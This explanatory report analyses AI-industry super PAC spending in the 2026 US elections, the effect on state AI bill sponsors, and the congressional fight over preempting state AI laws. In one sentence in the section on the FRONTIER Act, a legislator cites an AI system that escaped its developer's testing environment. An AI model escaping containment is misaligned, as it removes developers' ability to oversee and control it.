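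A super PAC funded by Larsen spent $980,000 to help Manny Rutinel in the June primary, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). News From The States' *Manny Rutinel wins Democratic primary in Colorado's 8th Congressional District* (2026) reports that super PACs spent $5 million or more supporting him, so Larsen's group accounted for less than a fifth. Groups that work to elect Latinos supplied $3 million of the total. Rutinel and his opponent, Shannon Bird, agreed on nearly everything, and he argued mainly that the district should have a Latino representative.

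A super PAC did attack Rutinel, but not over AI legislation. Women Vote, which works to elect women, spent about $1.3 million on advertisements against him, slightly more than Think Big had spent against Bores by mid-February. Rutinel led Bird by 26 points when the Associated Press called the primary. In November he unseated the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans (Doerfler, 2026, *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win*).

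### Doug Fiefia

Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google salesman, proposed a bill requiring AI companies to adopt child safety protocols. It would also have protected whistleblowers at those companies and required disclosure of risks, provisions that overlapped with SB 53. A House committee passed it unanimously. The Trump administration then sent the state Senate a letter calling the bill "unfixable", and it quickly died, according to Associated Press' *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026).

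Fiefia ran for the state Senate against the Republican incumbent, Daniel McCay, who was glad the bill had failed and said it "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". Fiefia campaigned mainly on AI and won the primary on 23 June. He told Axios that he would keep focusing on the same issues if he moved to the Senate.

Other explanations for this result are at least as good as voter support for AI regulation. McCay blamed the cost of gas, food and housing, and two other prominent Republican legislators lost the same night, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026). An analyst quoted in KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* thought Fiefia had worked harder than any legislative candidate he had seen in a long time. The AI networks were active in Utah that month, but the $1.3 million that Deseret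 News (2026) counted went to congressional primaries.

| Sponsor | State AI measure | Office sought | Super PAC money for, from AI groups or Larsen | AI super PAC money against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener | SB 1047 (vetoed), SB 53 (law) | US House | At least $3.5 million | None known | Won |
| Manny Rutinel | SB 24-205 (law) | US House | $980,000 in the primary | None known | Won |
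| Doug Fiefia | Transparency and child safety bill (died) | Utah Senate | None known | None known | Won primary |
| Micah Lasher | RAISE Act (co-sponsor) | US House | None known | None known | Won primary |
| Alex Bores | RAISE Act (lead sponsor) | US House | $19.3 million | $8.15 million | Lost primary |

### Byron Donalds and friendly money in Florida

In state races, Leading the Future's known spending supported candidates instead of attacking them. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported that by August the super PAC had endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures and spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas. Its largest known commitment was the $5 million it pledged in February to help Republican congressman Byron Donalds become governor of Florida.

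The pledge came while Governor Ron DeSantis, who could not run again because of term limits, was trying to pass an "AI Bill of Rights". It would have given parents control over how minors use AI and stopped AI systems from using people's likenesses without permission. The state Senate passed it overwhelmingly, but House Speaker Daniel Perez blocked it, preferring Trump's plan for a national policy. The next governor would have to decide whether to try again.

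On 4 March the network gave $3 million to its Florida committee, according to Jax Today (2026). Within about a month the committee had spent $2 million on advertisements for Donalds (WGCU, 2026). The advertisements promoted Trump's endorsement and did not mention AI.

Donalds then publicly distanced himself from the network. In Miami on 1 June, he said that states "need to lead when it comes to setting a regulatory framework" and promised to look again at DeSantis's bill, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy* (2026). In July he announced federal legislation on data centers. Public First began running ads supporting him in mid-July, praising him for "standing with Florida and against Washington" on protecting children.

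By mid-August each network had spent more than $2 million on Trump's pick for Florida governor, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026). Both networks said, with some reason, that he was sympathetic to them. In private conversations and questionnaires, he had endorsed the light federal standard that Leading the Future wants. Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a group that works on government ethics, said the rivals "agree money gets you in the room".

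Donalds won in November, leading David Jolly by 50.1% to 48.7% when the Associated Press called the race (Cameron and Commander, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*, 2026). He had raised over $150 million more than Jolly, according to Payne's *Florida stays red* (2026), so Leading the Future's pledge was worth about a thirtieth of his fundraising advantage. A candidate with that much money does not need to adopt one donor's positions, and the network's early support did not stop him from publicly taking the other side's position. That support may still make him more willing to hear the network out when he decides what to do about DeSantis's bill.

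### A simple model of deterrence

Whether the attack on Bores could deter other sponsors, as White thought it was meant to, depends on how a legislator weighs a bill against the risk of an attack. In the simplest version, she sponsors the bill if

V > p × C

where V is the bill's value to her, p is the chance she thinks she has of being attacked for it, and C is the harm an attack would do. V includes her belief in the policy as well as any votes, donors or publicity the bill brings her.

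The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the legislator cares enough about the bill to accept a 3-percentage-point lower chance of winning her next election, so V is 3 points. An attack would lower her chance by 20 points. If she thinks the chance of an attack is 10%, the expected loss is 2 points and she sponsors the bill. Then a super PAC spends millions of dollars against a colleague in another state, and she raises her estimate to 25%. The expected loss is now 5 points, so she drops the bill, even though the super PAC has spent nothing on her and may not know who she is.

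A network might spend $8 million against one state legislator to deter others. Suppose forty legislators are watching, and the attack persuades twelve of them to give up their bills. The network would have paid about $670,000 for each abandoned bill, probably less than the cost of a serious campaign against each sponsor. The attack is most likely to deter others if the target loses. If he wins, other legislators may conclude that such attacks do little harm, or even help.

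A network's budget also limits how many people it can attack, so each sponsor's risk depends on what the others do. Suppose the network can afford five attacks and picks its targets at random.

| Invented case | Chance of attack | Harm from an attack | Expected cost | Sponsor a bill worth 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 sponsors go ahead | 12.5% | 20 points | 2.5 points | Yes |
| 20 sponsors go ahead | 25% | 20 points | 5 points | No |
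| 20 go ahead, and allies defend anyone attacked | 25% | 8 points | 2 points | Yes |

If legislators expect many others to go ahead with AI bills, each of them is fairly safe. If they expect most of the others to give up, they give up too, because the few who remain would be easy targets. In that case the threat has worked without the network spending any money. Leading the Future had more than $20 million left at the end of September, which could therefore be a sign of either success or failure.

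Sponsors who are in contact with each other should be harder to deter, because each can see that others are going ahead. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead an AI task force of younger state legislators that includes Bores. According to the Associated Press, members trade ideas for bills and discuss how to deal with lobbyists.

The last case in the table is Public First's promise to defend sponsors, which lowers C only if a legislator believes it before she introduces her bill. The Manhattan race made the promise more believable, but it also showed the limits of Public First's help, because Bores still lost. Wiener's case is more encouraging for sponsors. He got millions of dollars in help and the industry didn't attack him, so the money raised the value of having sponsored a bill, though it also gave his opponent something to attack.

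The example's least realistic assumption is that targets are chosen at random. Leading the Future targeted a lead sponsor running for an open seat and ignored his co-sponsor in the same race. A legislator can reduce her risk by co-sponsoring somebody else's bill, or by writing one the industry can accept. Deterrence might therefore lead to weaker bills and fewer legislators willing to be lead sponsors, without changing the number of votes for AI regulation.

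### What happened to the bills

Bores told the Associated Press in April that if he lost, "that intimidation they're trying on Congress will be successful". After losing, he said his opponents had "learned just how ready people are to push back". Neither statement is good evidence of whether threats of spending deter legislators, because he was seeking votes in April and had supporters to console after the loss.

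No legislator appears to have said publicly that she dropped or softened an AI bill for fear of a super PAC. This is weak evidence that none did, because the admission would be embarrassing and legislators can usually give another reason. The sponsors who ran for office in 2026 are also a poor sample for judging deterrence, because most had written their bills before Leading the Future attacked anyone, and those who ran anyway were presumably the hardest to frighten.

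The number of AI bills gives little sign that threats of spending deter state legislators. They introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025, according to a count Meta cited, and the Associated Press found more than 1,000 proposals by April 2026. The two counts may use different definitions, and the second was made well before the end of the year. Most of these bills deal with subjects such as chatbots and fake pornography, so the total would barely change if the threats deterred a few bills on frontier AI.

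Public opinion may help explain why legislators kept trying. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, about three-quarters of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. About nine in ten Democrats and six in ten Republicans wanted it to be more involved, so V in the model is high.

Several important bills did fail or become weaker, but the reported causes were mostly governors, lobbyists and the White House.

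| Measure | What happened | Reported pressure |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Governor's objections, industry opposition |
| California SB 53 | Passed in a narrower form in September 2025 | Earlier veto, lobbying |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, then weakened | Governor's demand for a law like California's |
| Utah transparency and child safety bill | Died in the Senate in 2026 | White House letter |
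| Florida AI Bill of Rights | Failed in the House in 2026 | Speaker's support for Trump's policy |
| Louisiana and Missouri AI bills | Stalled by April 2026 | Trump administration's resistance |
| Illinois SB 315 | Became law in 2026 | – |

The veto of SB 1047 came eleven months before Leading the Future launched, so companies did not need an AI super PAC to stop a bill. Ordinary lobbying can overwhelm legislators by itself. Priestley said that 166 of Vermont's 482 registered lobbyists weighed in on her data privacy bill, which the governor vetoed. Like many state legislators, she also has a separate full-time job.

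New York is the hardest case to judge. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a month after Leading the Future named Bores as its target, and she was facing an election herself. The network may have made her more cautious. But she asked for a law resembling California's, which was weaker, and California had settled on that approach before the network attacked anyone, so she could have made the same request without a threat of campaign spending.

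Federal pressure is easier to see in the Republican states, though it is partly tied to elections. A Republican legislator who defies the White House risks a challenger with Trump's endorsement, which helped candidates far more than AI money did in the spring primaries. Fiefia defied the White House and won. DeSantis had no election ahead of him but still could not get his bill through the Florida House, where most of the legislators he had to persuade did have elections to think about.

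### What would count against deterrence

The best test would compare legislators who plan to run for Congress with those who are retiring and have less to lose. If the threat of spending works, the first group should become less willing than the second to lead AI bills. If both groups sponsor as many strong bills in 2027 as they did in 2025, that would be good evidence that the threat has failed. A drop in both groups would suggest another cause, such as a lack of interest or a new federal law.

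If a sponsor's next bill has penalties and duties at least as strict as the last one, the threat of spending probably did not deter them. A weaker bill is harder to interpret, because the sponsor may be afraid or may only be trying to avoid another veto. Comparing AI bills with data privacy bills could help separate the effect of campaign spending from that of lobbying, because technology companies lobby against both but the AI networks campaign mainly over AI.

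Illinois provides some evidence that threats of spending don't deter legislators. Leading the Future spent heavily there in the March primaries, yet the legislature then passed a frontier AI law. However, the network later endorsed that law, so legislators may have guessed that it wouldn't spend against them for passing it. A stricter bill would have been a better test of deterrence.

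## The November general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Bot Mutiny reported that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million of the general election total by 26 October, which leaves about $1.1 million for Public First. In July, Axios had interpreted the networks' filings as a sign that the biggest spending might still be to come.

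Leading the Future's final spending was about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites this figure from *WIRED*'s post-election tally.

In October, Public First put $3 million toward electing Scott Wiener, so its $1.1 million in the analysis cannot include that money. The network may have given the money to another group, which would mean it didn't count as the network's own advertising, or reported it too late for the analysis. Either way, the network did less in the autumn than it had planned in the summer, when Brad Carson said it would spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms.

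### The 5 percent finding

Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He combined FEC records with independent ratings of which races either side could win. The 5% is a share of all the direct spending, including the primaries. The published totals allow a rough check:

- Primaries and general election together: $50.7 million + $8.5 million = $59.2 million.
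- Contested general election races: 5% of $59.2 million = about $3 million.
- Contested races as a share of general election spending: $3 million ÷ $8.5 million = about 35%.

About a third of the autumn money went to contested races. The 5% share is much lower mainly because the networks had already spent heavily in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores's race. Without that race, it would be about 8%.

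The analysis also did not cover the last week of the campaign. Leading the Future spent roughly $2.6 million more after 26 October, but even if all of it had gone to contested races, the share would have risen only to about 9%.

The finding probably covers only the two main networks. The October campaigns of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance alone total more than $3 million.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races. This seems to contradict Sledge, but White also counted the crypto industry, which spent more than $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone.

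### South Carolina

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other general election candidate. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to Stan, though other counts are lower.

| Source | AI money for Graham |
|---|---|
| Gage, from FEC records on Transformer's tracker | $3.2 million |
| White, including the primary runoff | Nearly $4.1 million |
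| Rouhandeh, from third-quarter filings | $4.5 million |
| Stan | $4.8 million |

The counts probably differ in whether they include the runoff and in which committees they cover. By any of them, the network spent far more on Graham than on any other candidate of the autumn. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that she had received more than three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate in the country.

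He thought Graham received the money because the industry was "desperate to maintain allies in an increasingly hostile climate", not because she had championed AI. This explains why the network might rescue a Republican, but not why it chose her over the others who were in trouble. The network was already supporting her in the runoff for the Republican nomination, and winning that nomination in South Carolina would normally have made her a strong favorite in November. It may have backed her as a likely winner, as it had with other candidates all spring, and then had to defend her in a close race.

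Conditions were bad for Republicans. Democrats flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats, including one in Kansas, where no Democrat had won a Senate race since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Data centers had also become unpopular. In a May Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed having one built in their community. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about President Trump's data center plans than about the cost of living.

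Andrews won. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) called it one of the most shocking Senate results of the night. The defeat shows that $4.8 million was not enough to save Graham, but it is weaker evidence that voters punished Graham for taking AI money. Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas, Iowa and Texas, where White counted either no AI money or less than $200,000 for each Republican. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more voters named corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war as a major factor in their choice than named AI.

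### Other contested races

*Fortune* found that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races, Stan reported. The table combines results from White and Gage. Much of the networks' money had gone into the primaries, so the table shows whom they supported during the year, and only partly what they did in the autumn.

| Race | Network's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
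| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost to Don Davis |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |
| Ohio 7th | Public First: Brian Poindexter (D) | Won |
| Pennsylvania 7th | Public First: Bob Brooks (D) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
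| Alabama 2nd | Public First: Rhett Marques (R) | Lost to Shomari Figures |
| Texas 9th | Public First: Alex Mealer (R) | Lost |
| Texas 35th | Public First: Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Lost |

Flint's defeat must have surprised Leading the Future. When the network first pledged to support him in April, Fox News described his district as reliably Republican. After helping him win the primary, American Mission spent another $590,428 on him, according to Stan. The race was still too close to call the morning after the election, but two days later Gage reported that Flint had lost.

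Gage also writes that Leading the Future entered three competitive general election races (Graham, Flint and Buckhout) and lost them all. This is slightly too harsh. By White's account, the network spent its money for Buckhout on her primary, and the general election spending came from Guardrails Alliance, which spent $612,000 against her. Gage herself treats Moskowitz as an exception to the network's run of wins in safe seats, so his race arguably counts as competitive too.

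All of the Democrats Public First supported in the table won, and all of the Republicans except Ricketts lost. Its clearest general election effort was in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against Rutinel's opponent, Gabe Evans. In Alabama, it had spent $960,000 to help Marques win his primary, but he lost to the incumbent Democrat in a district that Republicans had redrawn in their own favor. The network had tried to build support for AI safety in both parties, but most of the Republicans it had helped in competitive districts will not be in the next Congress.

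The committees that attacked candidates did better. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Gage counts this as "11 for 11", but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so only ten candidates lost. She warns that most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, the Los Angeles Democrat, and a swing between the parties cannot explain his defeat.

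Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, the Democrat whom Fairshake had helped defeat two years earlier. The crypto industry spent $64 million on the race, its largest total for any single contest and far more than the AI groups spent there.

Another industry-aligned group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republicans in several Senate races. It spent $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine, just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa, all of whom lost.

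### Why the networks spent so little

Outside observers mostly point to fear of a backlash. Sledge reported that campaign finance and industry observers thought the super PACs had realized how far the public had turned against AI. One of them, Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Even if a super PAC leaves AI out of its advertisements, an opponent can tell voters who paid for them. South Carolina weakens this explanation, because Leading the Future spent the most there on a candidate whose opponent was campaigning against data centers.

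The network may also have wanted to avoid taking sides in the fight for control of Congress. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that the goal of supporting candidates in safe seats "may just be to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", because a few members can be enough to stop a bill. Leading the Future says any federal AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so it has good reason not to anger either party. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October, according to Rouhandeh. That favors Republicans, but a partisan group would not have spent so much on Democrats. Graham is again an exception, unless the network thought her seat was safe when it first supported her.

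Leading the Future says it was saving money for later. Gage reports that after the election it said it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares". A group would probably say this after a disappointing election anyway, but the network had already described its goal as "enduring infrastructure" when it launched in 2025.

Critics of the network, including Hashim and Irwin at Transformer, put more weight on the loss of donors such as Greg Brockman. The network could still have afforded to spend more, but a group that doesn't expect new donations has to make its cash last. The loss of donors may therefore be one reason it was saving for 2028.

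Cost probably mattered too, since a few million dollars can dominate a House primary but makes little difference in a close Senate race. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general election races and spent $58.6 million on those three. That was nearly six times what Leading the Future spent on the whole general election.

Autumn advertising was predictably expensive, and the network had wanted allies in both parties from the start, so these reasons can explain why it preferred primaries but not why it pulled back during the year. Public opinion and the donors' enthusiasm did change in 2026, so they better explain the retreat. Their effects are hard to separate because unpopularity may have driven some donors away.

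None of this explains Public First's small total very well. Its position on AI was popular, and as far as is publicly known, it had lost no major donor. But it had already spent $13.2 million on Bores, and it could not spend the $40 million from Anthropic on election advertising.

### Remaining money and plans

Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign, according to *WIRED*. Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis put the network's remaining money at $34 million in late October. Advertising in the last week cannot explain a gap that large, so the two figures probably cover different dates or different committees. The super PACs' post-election reports to the FEC were due on 3 December. Public First's nonprofit does not have to tell the FEC how much cash it holds, so outsiders cannot calculate how much that network has left.

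Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, and Carson said, "We showed our might." The industry lost its most expensive race, but many of its favored candidates won safe seats. Carson's boast is hard to reconcile with his own network's losses in its biggest race of the year, in Manhattan, and in most of its competitive Republican seats in November.

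Guardrails Alliance, which had less to explain away, told reporters that its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic". Like the other two groups, it plans to stay in politics, so any candidate Leading the Future supports in 2028 could be attacked for having that support.

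## The campaign for a federal law that overrides state AI laws

The industry-aligned donors' main goal was a federal law. A super PAC can intimidate legislators or help elect a friendly governor in one state, but only a federal law can override AI laws in every state. Congress had not passed one by December 2026. Two attempts failed in 2025, and after the November 2026 elections the Democratic sponsor of the leading House bill began changing it to preserve stronger state laws.

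### Two defeats in 2025

The first attempt failed before Leading the Future existed. In the first half of 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Unlike ordinary preemption, a moratorium only pauses states' authority and need not set any federal rules, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

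Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again looking for votes for preemption by 19 November. This time they hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. State officials of both parties objected. In *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*, Whitford (2025) quoted James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, who called preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice".

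In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributed both failures to the lack of a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws. Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* called preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology, because Republican states were writing their own rules and many of their members of Congress were reluctant to override those rules.

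Donald Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some funding from a federal broadband program.

### Proposals in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework would have stopped states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would have kept their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. They could also have decided where data centers go and how their own police and schools use AI.

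Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year override of state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research group, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but thought Congress should not pass it as written. The group wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. It would require large developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents. The duties would depend on the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Obernolte's office. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations"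 on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar over the draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models. According to Stan, it would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests.

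Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that Trump still opposed regulation and that Congress was far from a consensus. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

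### The position in December

On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revision changed section 9(b) to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

The difference could greatly affect developers. Suppose the federal act gave them ten days to report a critical incident. If this were a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's 15-day deadline would be too lenient. Under the July wording, a state could not have added a shorter deadline.

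Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take office in January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Justice Department can still challenge state AI laws under Trump's order, but those laws remain in force unless a court blocks or a state repeals them.

### Did campaign money move votes in Congress?

Leading the Future could try to elect members who already favored preemption, but new members elected in November could not vote on the 2026 bills. The network had entered nearly 30 races by late June, and even 30 new House members would be only about a seventh of a majority. Several of its candidates, such as Chris Gober, already held views similar to its own, so their later votes will not be evidence that its money changed their minds.

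A few allies in Congress who could block a bill would help the network against strict federal rules but not against state laws, which stay in force when Congress does nothing. A few allies on the relevant committee could be more useful if a bill was already likely to pass and they could influence its wording.

The network could also reward members who wrote preemption bills. American Mission supported Obernolte, but the money cannot explain his original position, because he voted for the House budget bill containing the moratorium in May 2025, three months before Leading the Future launched. The money may have encouraged him to continue, or shown other Republicans that writing such bills brings support, but there is no public evidence of either.

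The FRONTIER Act, whose three Democratic sponsors were willing to limit state laws, appeared exactly one month after Alex Bores lost his primary. The attack on Bores may have been a warning to members of Congress as well as state legislators, but the timing looks like a coincidence, since Trahan had published the earlier draft nineteen days before that vote. The sponsors gave other reasons for the bill, though they would hardly have admitted to fearing a super PAC. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and wanted a bill that could become law before the end of the session.

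Build American AI started a $10 million advertising campaign for preemption in late November 2025, when Republicans had already been promoting it for several days. Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption* described the campaign as a three-week push and called its arguments "not unreasonable". The campaign acknowledged the need for a federal framework, though the network had not proposed any wording for one. Other parts of the effort were less serious, such as when Leading the Future called a major AI safety organization "the Germans" because of an inaccurate location feature on X.

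Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the defense bill little more than a week after the advertisements began. Trump's executive order followed soon after, but the timing is weak evidence that the campaign influenced him. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht attributes the order to David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and describes it as a promise that supporters of preemption then had to fulfill in Congress. The White House was also annoyed with Leading the Future at the time.

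Three prominent politicians did change what they said or were willing to accept, but all of them moved toward stricter rules or stronger state powers:

- Ted Cruz pushed for preemption without a meaningful federal standard in 2025. By September 2026 he was negotiating over a bill with strict federal duties, though it would still have overridden state laws. He does not face voters again until 2030, so campaign money is an unlikely explanation.
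- Lori Trahan praised "a single, clear national standard" in July and proposed a floor in November, after her party had won the House and no longer needed to concede as much.
- Byron Donalds said states should take the lead after Leading the Future had spent heavily to make him governor of Florida.

These changes are not good evidence that Public First's money worked either. New AI incidents, public opinion and the Democratic victory could also explain them. A series of votes on preemption would allow a better test, but the Senate's 99–1 vote came before either network existed, and neither chamber is known to have held a comparable vote since.

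### The case for one national standard

State legislatures enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. A business operating nationwide might have to follow different rules on testing, disclosure and liability in each state. Large companies can hire more lawyers, but small ones may decide not to offer their products in some states.

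CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster. Broadband Breakfast noted that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws do not slow businesses' use of AI much, nearly all of the savings would disappear.

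The White House's argument about interstate development does not depend on a cost estimate. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a strict law in California can affect people in Texas, who cannot vote in California. Some of the dangers from advanced AI also concern national security, and states have little experience with export controls or foreign intelligence.

### The case for keeping state laws

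The main objection to overriding state laws is that Congress may replace working protections with weaker ones or, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, with nothing. Even a good federal law could become outdated, because Congress finds it hard to pass or revise technology legislation. If that law also stopped states from acting, nobody could quickly close a gap in the rules after a new kind of accident.

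The enacted frontier laws are also less burdensome than the phrase "fifty different rulebooks" suggests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals failed and that more modest ones, which followed existing industry practice, became law. A large developer can meet both New York's and California's reporting deadlines by following New York's, which is shorter.

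The patchwork argument is stronger for laws on everyday uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, than for frontier safety laws, because many ordinary businesses use AI to screen job applicants, while only a few very rich companies train frontier models. The FRONTIER Act deals only with frontier developers, so even with its original preemption clause, it would have done little for a small company facing different AI hiring rules in each state.

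The Center for American Progress recommends following the Clean Air Act, which sets a federal baseline and leaves states some authority. A baseline would protect people in states that have passed no AI law. It would not guarantee the uniform rules the industry wants, although a strong baseline might give states less reason to write their own laws.

### What the networks would accept

The table compares the federal laws each network would probably accept, based on the networks' public statements and the priorities Public First Action shares with Anthropic.

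| Federal law | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with no federal safety rules | Might accept it, though it says it wants a national framework | Would oppose it |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced in July | Would probably accept it | Would accept it only if convinced that it was stronger than the state laws |
| Senate draft that overrides state laws but lets Washington block unsafe models | Unclear | Would probably accept it if the tests and powers were strong enough |
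| Federal floor that leaves stronger state laws in force | Would probably oppose it | Would probably accept it |

The July bill is the hardest to classify as a gain or a loss for Public First. Its independent audits go beyond California's SB 53, but it would have stopped states from adding stronger duties later. A supporter of AI safety could reasonably accept that limit on states in exchange for the audits, or prefer to wait for a better bill.

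Leading the Future would have trouble opposing the Senate draft openly because it has been asking for a national framework for over a year. But its donors objected to state laws partly because they feared strict regulation, and a federal power to stop a model's release could cost them far more than a $1 million fine in New York.

### OpenAI's September proposal

During 2026, OpenAI's position moved away from Leading the Future's original campaign. In a policy agenda on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) supported the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps toward a national framework. The company wanted a comprehensive federal framework, once Congress had passed it, to preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks".

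On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI models can do. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to pass a law before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents. He said the law should apply to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems and exempt start-ups and small developers.

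Until Congress acted, Lehane wanted states to continue to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". OpenAI endorsed four more California bills that day:

- SB 813 would create a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would set rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 would require protections for minors who use companion chatbots.
- AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic genes, or the machines that produce them, to follow federal screening standards.

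Lehane wrote that the company had not endorsed some of these bills before but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He called the overall approach "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar safeguards and Congress later makes them national law.

OpenAI's president had helped fund Leading the Future, yet the company was now encouraging the state laws that the network had spent the previous autumn warning about. OpenAI may still have wanted preemption, since Lehane did not withdraw the June position and still preferred that the federal government be responsible for independent assessments. The four bills had also already passed the legislature, so OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them, although Governor Newsom could still veto them.

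OpenAI's new position made it harder for Leading the Future to say that it spoke for the AI industry. The group's aim of a national framework was still compatible with OpenAI's, but OpenAI, one of the country's leading AI companies, no longer supported the group's claim that state laws were harming American AI.

### Prospects after the November elections

The results made a weak preemption law much less likely. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats before the election. In a letter of 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, estimated that his party could hold as many as 56 seats in the new Senate (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The table uses that figure and assumes that the members of each party all vote the same way.

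| What is needed | Before the election | With 56 Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic votes for a Republican bill to reach 60 | 7 | 16 |
| Republican votes for a Democratic bill to reach 60 | 13 | 4 |
| Republican votes for Democrats to override a presidential veto | 20 | 11 |

Democrats could therefore come close to passing a bill in the Senate on their own, but it would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, which would take many Republican votes.

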